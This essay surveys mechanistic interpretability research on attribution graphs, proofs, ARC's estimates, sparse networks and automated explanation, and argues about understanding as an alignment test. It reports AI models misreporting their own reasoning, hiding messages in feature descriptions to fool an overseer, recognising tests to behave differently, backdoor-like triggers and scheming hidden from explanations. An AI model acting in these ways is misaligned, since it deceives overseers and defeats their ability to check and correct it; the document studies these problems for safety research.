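The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5, using one contribution from the first digit, g, and one from the second, h. It is active when g + h is positive. To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs both of these to be positive:

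g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3)

Their total is then positive. The same four terms also make up g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4), so at least one of these sums must be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. If the model has separate features for particular pairs, a later feature can respond to any of the pairs that give the right digit. For instance, "ends in 5" features receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

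The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group of features in turn.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" on the first number | The last-digit pathway weakens, the size pathway stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9" on the second number | The model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size pathway weakens and the last-digit pathway is unaffected |
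| The "6 + 9" table entry | The model's answers spread over a range of about 5 |

These results are good evidence that the pathways exist in the original model and are largely separate. They also show that the explanation is coarse, since the graph correctly predicts which digit will be wrong but not what it will become. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 and 9 instead of 6 and 9, but by the same logic the second intervention should have produced 92, and it produced 91.

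Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, describe addition in language models differently. They found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and proposed that models add using a version of the clock algorithm. The two accounts overlap, since a feature for the last digit repeats every ten numbers, as a position on a circle can. But some features that mattered in Anthropic's graphs, such as one for numbers starting with 9, don't fit the circle description.

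### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When they traced the "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before, including the rough estimate and the last digit. The reply is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9, but its account of the tens doesn't match the mechanism they found.

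They think the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but it had no such guide when it learned to add. The graph doesn't rule out carrying, because some could be hidden in the error terms. But the pathways already account for the answer without it, and the interventions support them.

The model gave "95" straight away, with no written steps that it could have reported afterwards. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even when a model writes out its working before it answers, the account is only sometimes accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step that Claude described. When it required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When given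 a hint about the final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate values that would lead to that answer.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude can describe and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If the addition pathways are part of this automatic processing, that would help explain why the model described a different method. Either way, the model's description of how it reached an answer is behavioural evidence, and researchers need internal evidence to check it.

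### Planning a rhyme

In a second example, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which helped set up the comparison. The researchers had expected to find no planning ahead, with the model choosing each word as it went along and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

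Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" produced a line ending in "green". The same change at other positions had no effect on the last word. Lindsey and colleagues then added features for a planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

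### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the researchers say they have described only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Anthropic's summary, a person needs a few hours to understand each circuit, even for prompts of tens of words.

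The error terms are one reason for the failures. They influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the other 39% came from error terms. Error terms can be a much bigger problem on unusual prompts. When the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and capitals, Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. People who want to get round a model's safeguards write prompts like this, so the method is weakest on some of the inputs that matter most for safety.

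The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers. The researchers discovered this by comparing the Jordan question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". They would have missed it if they had looked only at the Jordan graph.

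Tests of the connections gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's calculated influence on other features with the effect of removing it from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the stand-in and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine of about 0.8), but the difference grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed several features at once, tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Such experiments can confirm the broad outline of a circuit but are a weak test of individual connections.

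### Why attention looks where it does

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the explanation. Suppose Claude gets a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original kind of graph shows that Claude answered "B" because attention heads copied information from option B. It doesn't show why they attended to that option, which is what a reader would want to know.

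Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

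The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. For the question about the war, the important keys were "correct answer" features on 1945. The heads generally attended to such features, and did so more strongly when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer towards that option.

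This leaves the question of how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers traced the "correct answer" features to others representing 1945 and the end of the war, but error terms hid the rest. Their method also doesn't automatically show why an attention head ignored the other positions. Because it uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, influences that pass through the MLPs are no longer simple proportions.

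A team at Fudan University has since built replacement models with readable parts for attention as well as MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in this way. The problem is not solved, however. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 paper that proposes another method, starts from the premise that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

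### When the stand-in works differently

A stand-in can produce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number it receives. Two simple neurons per number are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained to imitate the layer on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then repeated one input, with three numbers set to 1 and the rest to 0, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once.

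The original layer processes that input like any other. But the transcoder's training penalises active features, and recognising the input takes only one feature instead of the three needed to compute the answer. Similarly, if "36 + 59 = 95" appeared very often in a transcoder's training text, the graph might show a memorised answer even though the model was adding the numbers.

In this example, Olah largely removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, because superposition would blur these responses.

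Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps a model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. Training penalizes active features, so the transcoder can reduce the penalty by using a feature that writes directly to a late layer and skips an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related risk on a prompt about Copenhagen. Single-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

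Arora and colleagues, in work associated with the research lab Transluce, avoided these problems by tracing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly, without a trained stand-in. Lindsey and colleagues had asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin alongside a direct shortcut. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama. Finding similar circuits through features in one model and neurons in another makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artefact of the transcoder.

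*ADAG* (2026) automates much of the remaining manual work. It groups the parts of such a graph by what influences them and what they influence, then has a language model write the descriptions. It can process a whole set of questions about capitals, whereas the earlier studies relied on people to read each graph. The descriptions still need checking, because even experts mislabel features. Working from ordinary text alone, Ameisen and colleagues mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

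### From this prompt to the next

An attribution graph uses active features to explain why a model gave one token a particular score on one prompt. It treats the attention patterns as fixed and leaves part of the influence unexplained, as error terms. Explaining a 500-token answer would take 500 graphs, or about 1,500 hours at three hours each, though many of the graphs would presumably share parts.

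The model's weights don't change between prompts, so some of the explanation of one output may apply to others. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 + 9" feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The graph for 36 + 59 could not have shown that the feature also helps with citations.

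Other parts of the explanation, such as the attention patterns and error terms, change with the prompt, and a feature that was just below its threshold may become active. Ameisen and colleagues compare their adapted stand-in to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is accurate near one point and can be badly wrong further away. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so even the same output can come from different features.

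A model can use a different mechanism for a similar question. Claude did not use its method for 36 + 59 when Kamath and colleagues asked it whether 18 + 5 = 23. They found no clear sign that it worked out the sum and compared the result with 23. Instead, certain attention heads seemed to check whether the numbers fit together, partly by using features for numbers that are 5 apart.

Studying several examples doesn't necessarily reveal the general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku read years. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head looks back from the second token to the first. From the examples they traced, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried the years in turn, they found that it attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that their explanations of individual examples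 hadn't pointed to.

An auditor faces the same difficulty with a graph of an honest answer, because another prompt might activate a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say their method might catch a problem by luck but would be quite likely to miss the computation that matters. If an audit of this kind found nothing wrong, they would treat that as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

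## From one act to every act: guarantees, simpler networks and automation

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, whereas a full mechanistic explanation would cover every act. "Every act" could mean what a model does on most inputs in a large sample, or on all inputs, including ones no tester has thought of. If the model works as an agent, the explanation also has to cover long runs in which the model uses tools and reacts to the results. Some researchers try to prove or estimate what a network will do on inputs nobody has run. Others train simpler networks or use AI to produce the explanations.

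### What a 99.9% explanation can leave out

Suppose researchers collect a million conversations and can explain what the model did in 99.9% of them, leaving 1,000 unexplained. Suppose also that one kind of request, which appears once in 100,000 conversations, makes the model put a security hole in the code it writes. The sample contains about ten such requests, and all ten could be among the unexplained 1,000.

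Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem too, since 10,000 random conversations have a 90% chance of containing no such request. But a product with 100 million conversations a day would write the faulty code about 1,000 times a day.

A larger sample helps only if the trigger can occur in it. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of today's conversations contains that trigger, but the weights must already contain the mechanism that detects it.

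An auditor would want the explanation to cover every input the system might realistically receive, including those written to make it misbehave, but nobody has a precise description of that set. The explanation doesn't need to cover every possible input, because most strings of tokens are gibberish that nobody will type. It should still cover more than ordinary text, since attackers search for strange prompts that get round safeguards, and agents read web pages that their developers didn't choose.

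### A day of agent work

An agent consists of a language model and a harness (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and keeps track of what has happened so far.

Suppose an agent working on a programming project calls its model 2,000 times in a day, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. That makes a million tokens, each with its own computation. At three hours per attribution graph, explaining them all would take three million hours, or 1,500 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so a million tokens would involve about 1.3 trillion neuron activations. Even if we count only the roughly 286,000 neurons per token required for the model to predict nearly as well as usual, the total would be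 nearly 300 billion. Ten such agents working together would multiply these figures by ten.

Many of these computations would be alike, and a good account of the weights could cover them all, but it still wouldn't explain the run. Suppose the agent writes in its notes that the tests in one folder are unreliable, and 300 calls later it reads the note and ignores a failing test. A graph of the later call would correctly trace the decision to the note. To find out why the note was there, researchers would have to go back to the call that produced it and check whether the harness had shortened the notes in between. If another company's agent wrote the note, the researchers might not have access to the weights they need.

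Small errors also add up over a run. An explanation that correctly predicts 99.9% of calls, with independent errors, has only a 14% chance of predicting all 2,000 calls in a run correctly.

### Proofs that need an explanation

A proof about a network's weights could cover inputs that nobody has tried, and such proofs are possible in principle for networks of simple ReLU neurons. Each neuron is either off, with an activation of zero, or on. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with only 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that there is probably no method that is fast in every case. They still verified some properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft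 collisions, by ruling out most combinations without examining each one.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations to shorten such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLPs, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can run each network on all of them. This proves that the network is correct on about 99.9% of them, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network.

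The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, which makes a shorter proof possible. For a given largest number, the proof checks the combination of other numbers that would draw the most attention away from it. If the network gets that case right, it must also get the easier ones right. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, which here means about 64 times fewer cases. Proofs of this kind guaranteed an accuracy of about 95%. Still shorter proofs, which relied more heavily on the explanation, guaranteed about 80% at best.

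Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more mechanistic understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Researchers can therefore score an explanation without asking whether a person finds it convincing. A computer checks the proof, so a wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee or none, but not a false one.

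The main obstacle was noise. If a proof replaces a table of weights with a simple pattern, it has to allow for everything the pattern leaves out. These leftovers mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to the largest possible error. If that allowance doubled at every layer, it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁹ over the 96 layers of GPT-3. It is also less clear what to prove about larger models, because "never helps anyone build a weapon" is harder to define formally than "outputs the largest number".

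### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to relax the demand for proof. Its researchers look for estimates that treat whatever remains unexplained as random unless an explanation gives a reason not to. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the main intended use, which is to build a detector for catastrophic outputs and then estimate how often the model would trigger it.

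Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total. But if that understanding were wrong, and the conditions shared a hidden cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

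ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and does not generalise from examples. Suppose no known structure would make a network output 1 more often than 0 on average, but the network is run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 on all of them. A statistician would guess that it nearly always outputs 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would include those hundred results but stay the same for all other inputs until an explanation covered them.

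The programme rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. To stop the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A stronger version adds that finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If finding it took as long as training, a model with an explanation would cost developers about twice as much as one without.

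These explanations are for algorithms to use, and ARC expects that people may find them as hard to read as the network. ARC's programme therefore doesn't depend on the explanatory optimism described earlier. ARC aims for a complete account of the network without expecting anyone to understand it.

### From 10 weights to 432

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a set of tiny networks as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain a whole model. ARC's *AlgZoo* also proposes a definition of full understanding based on surprise, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. An explanation is complete if the total surprise, from the facts it relies on and from anything it fails to predict, is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training the network.

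The smallest example has 10 weights and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one mistake in 13,000. The researchers' explanation uses these facts:

| What they checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in four regions of the input | 4 bits |
| That two pairs of coefficients match to within one part in 2,048 | 22 bits |

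The total is 40 bits. They calculated the error rate almost exactly from these facts, so nothing else was left to explain. They think training plausibly had to do about 40 bits' worth of selection to make the coefficients match so closely, so they count the network as fully understood.

The next network they studied has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers. They believe they "more-or-less" understand it. Another, with 432 weights, does the same for ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its 16 neurons do (one keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the latest) and used the same idea to build a network by hand, which was right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and they had no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that could compete with running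 it on examples. They would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough, even though GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many weights as this network.

This standard is stricter than the one most researchers use. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network with over 200,000 weights does modular addition, but they tested the network's accuracy by running it instead of deriving the accuracy from their explanation.

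### Beating random sampling on untrained networks

ARC's strongest published result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them on any input.

For example, if a ReLU neuron's incoming total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average activation is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole layers. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer's weights transform it in turn. They track the averages, how the neurons vary together, and some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

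For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods did about as well as sampling that used 10 to 100 times as much computing power. With two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much to match them. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although their theory predicts that it would do better again in wider networks.

The methods were especially good at estimating rare events. Guessing that a rare event never happens gives a very small absolute error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares this to guessing that a random combination won't open a lock, which takes no knowledge of the lock. Wu and colleagues therefore measured errors relative to the true probability. Using as much computing power as 5,695 random samples require, the methods estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of under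 30%. That many samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time.

None of this yet applies to trained networks, which have the structure that an auditor wants to know about. Wu and colleagues expect to need access to the training process to find that structure. They also assumed that inputs follow a simple mathematical distribution, which ordinary text doesn't. Hilton's team had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from real transformers with one to four layers. Their methods based on the models' internals did better than simple random sampling but worse than more sophisticated sampling that didn't use the internals. The Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd have launched a public contest to improve the center's algorithms, again for random networks.

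### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, returned in 2026 to run ARC. He has also joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume about surprising patterns in their fields. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it. He gives this less than an even chance, though he is somewhat encouraged that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they find.

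Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes what ARC would do if its research succeeds. ARC would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

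Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended a series of posts about the difficulties by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. The discussion of those posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, includes a fundamental objection to the plan. ARC's explanations are meant to show why a model performs well in training. If a model is secretly waiting for a chance to act against its developers, this may make no difference to its performance. Nothing would then lead the search for an explanation to include the scheming, unless it also included countless other irrelevant details. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied that the group had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

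### Networks with most of the connections removed

Another option is to train a network that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

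They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

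The circuit for quotation marks has just 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the model's prediction. The parts of this circuit are single neurons and weights, whereas the smallest parts in Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 picks a name were whole attention heads.

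A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. In an invented example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Among 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, below the threshold, so the model would wrongly close the list with one bracket. The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the opposite error, two closing brackets where one was correct, by putting stray brackets in a comment. They could work out which unusual inputs would cause errors before trying them, which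 is the clearest benefit of explaining a mechanism instead of a sample.

The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model, and they have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits they studied in detail were also among the simplest. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already having the task in mind.

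To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators called bridges linking their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, but don't show that they compute in the same way. The ordinary model also had only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models of narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, which would take less work than explaining everything.

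A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights have recognisable functions outside any particular task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models did, far more than in ordinary models, including a 70-million-weight version of Pythia. Explaining weights one by one would avoid the need to list every behaviour first, but so far it works only in models built for the purpose.

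### AI that explains AI

Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person 40 years. Researchers therefore increasingly ask AI to do this work, as with Goodfire's recent neuron descriptions. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of good parts to describe is holding automation back, so sparse circuits might help with automation too.

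An early attempt was the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron based on passages that activated it. Another copy of GPT-4 used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

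In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident and found many errors despite the high scores. Some texts that should have activated a neuron didn't, and others activated it unexpectedly. When they changed the neurons' activations, they also found little or no evidence that the neurons caused the model to use the concepts described.

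Later systems run experiments as well as writing descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes one that studies image networks. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs in collars, the agent can generate pictures of dogs without collars and collars without dogs, measure the neuron's response and revise its hypothesis. The researchers scored it partly on artificial neurons whose function they had chosen, and its descriptions were about as good as those of human experts. Such tests have a known right answer, but artificial neurons may be tidier than real ones. Researchers could instead check whether an agent rediscovers published circuits, but the agent may have been trained on those papers.

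An automated agent can test many explanations quickly, which makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad explanations, and an agent tries 100 bad explanations of the same circuit. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the agent reports only that one, readers won't know how many others failed. Researchers can guard against this by withholding some inputs and interventions from the agent and using them for a single final test.

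### Explanations nobody has read

If AI writes a million descriptions, people can read only a few of them. Suppose they check 300 at random and find no mistakes. They can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the descriptions are wrong, which still allows for nearly 10,000 errors. If the errors are accidental, this might be good enough for many purposes. But an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism needs to know that the wrong descriptions aren't the ones that would have revealed it.

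The errors might also be deliberate. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025), Lermen and colleagues instructed language models to describe features so as to hide harmful ones from a language model acting as overseer. The models wrote innocent-looking descriptions containing hidden messages for one another, and these scored about as well as honest descriptions. The experiment shows that such scores don't rule out deception, but because the models were told to deceive, it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

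The survey by Barez and colleagues treats automation as a research direction of its own, covering guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis. Christiano warns that in AI safety generally, people will become the bottleneck if AI research remains "slop" that looks good in the short term, and they may be unable to tell whether a threat reported by an AI assistant is real. He is still hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible.

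A simple program can check every step of a compact proof, so nobody has to trust or even read the explanation behind it. An AI could therefore supply explanations that no person understands, and people would only need to understand the statement proved and trust the checker. ARC's estimates offer less protection, because an explanation that omits a hidden connection can make a dangerous event seem much less likely than it is. Neither approach has yet produced a useful guarantee for a language model. Both also require someone to define in advance what the model must not do, in terms precise enough for a computer to check.

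## Why understanding is proposed as a test of alignment, and whether it must be complete

Many researchers want to explain networks completely because of an argument about alignment. The argument has four premises:

1. Good behaviour in tests does not show that a model has good aims, because a model that recognises tests can act like one that shares its developers' goals.
2. A model's internal computation and its input together fix what it does in situations nobody has tested.
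3. People can obtain a true enough account of that computation.
4. The account would show whether the model's aims match what its developers intended.

If all four are true, people could learn from a model's internals what they can't learn by testing it. Supporters of the argument disagree about how much of the model the explanation has to cover.

### What good behaviour shows

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may have some value, but nobody would rely on them. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, still uses such tests on its models.

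How much a good result is worth depends on how often a model with harmful aims would give itself away. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has such aims. They run 1,000 tests and the model passes them all, as a model with good aims always would. If s is the chance that a model with harmful aims would also pass them all, the remaining chance of harmful aims is

0.1 × s / (0.1 × s + 0.9)

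| How a model with harmful aims would behave | s | Remaining chance of harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises no tests and fails 1% of them | 0.00004 | 0.0005% |
| It recognises nine tests in ten and fails 1% of the others | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| It recognises every test | 1 | 10% |

If the model fails to recognise one test in ten, developers can compensate by running more tests, and 10,000 would reduce the 3.9% to 0.0005%. But more tests don't help if the model recognises all of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If developers write all their tests in a style that the model has learned to spot, the last row applies without their knowing it.

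Models recognise some tests. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness, its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real use. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, recommends this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he expects models to eventually recognise these tests too, because the records come from the past, which differs systematically from the present. A programming task from last year, for example, might mention software versions that are now out of date.

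A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason without recognising that it is being tested. Suppose developers reward a model for writing code that passes automatic checks. The model might learn to aim for correct code, or just for passing the checks. Wherever the checks are thorough, both aims lead to the same code, so the developers can't tell from the code which aim the model has. Hubinger wants models to behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can expect them to keep behaving well where nobody can check.

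Good behaviour is therefore evidence about a model's aims. It can be strong evidence when the model is bad at spotting tests, but it weakens as models get better at spotting them.

### What the weights settle

For a single token, it is nearly true by definition that the computation and the input determine the model's probabilities. The software usually picks the token at random according to those probabilities, so the computation and the input don't fix which token it picks. Chips also round numbers, so when two tokens have almost equal scores, the order in which a chip adds things up can decide between them.

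A model's internals are worth examining because they can contain mechanisms for misbehaviour that ordinary tests would not trigger. Hilton imagines a model that misbehaves only once it detects that the year is 2032, but whose mechanism for doing so is already present today.

The premise is still true for an agent, but it guarantees less, because much of an agent's input depends on what it and other agents did earlier. Someone with a perfect account of the model might know that it deletes any folder it takes for a duplicate, but not whether it will ever mistake an important folder for one. The account would also hold for only one set of weights, so a developer who updates a model every month would need twelve accounts a year, or a way to show what each update had changed.

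Someone can understand an algorithm completely and still be unable to predict when it will do a particular thing. Many programs store a scrambled version of a password, from which nobody can feasibly work out the original. If typing the right password unlocks a hidden function, a programmer reading the code can see what the function does but not which password unlocks it. A network could in principle contain something similar. An auditor who found it would know that the model was unsafe, which matters most, but could not list the inputs to avoid.

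### What an account of the computation would need

An explanation that is "true enough" has to hold on inputs where nobody has checked it, because those are the inputs an auditor worries about. To guard against merely plausible explanations, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. Cammarata thinks the outlook is far better than he had feared, because he now finds most single neurons understandable. An explanation also has to be ready in time to affect a decision. A perfect one that took three years would probably describe a model its developers had already replaced.

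Even with a full mechanistic explanation, somebody would have to decide which goal, if any, the model's algorithm pursues. They would also need a statement of the developers' intentions precise enough to compare with that goal, but developers have no definite intention for most situations a model will encounter.

### From a second chance to a brain scan

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), written after much discussion with Olah, gave an early version of the argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Olah saw auditing as the most important use of interpretability. Before releasing a system, developers would use every tool they had to check whether it had learned the right thing. If it had learned a dangerous substitute, they would throw it away and train another. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", the golf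 term for a free second shot.

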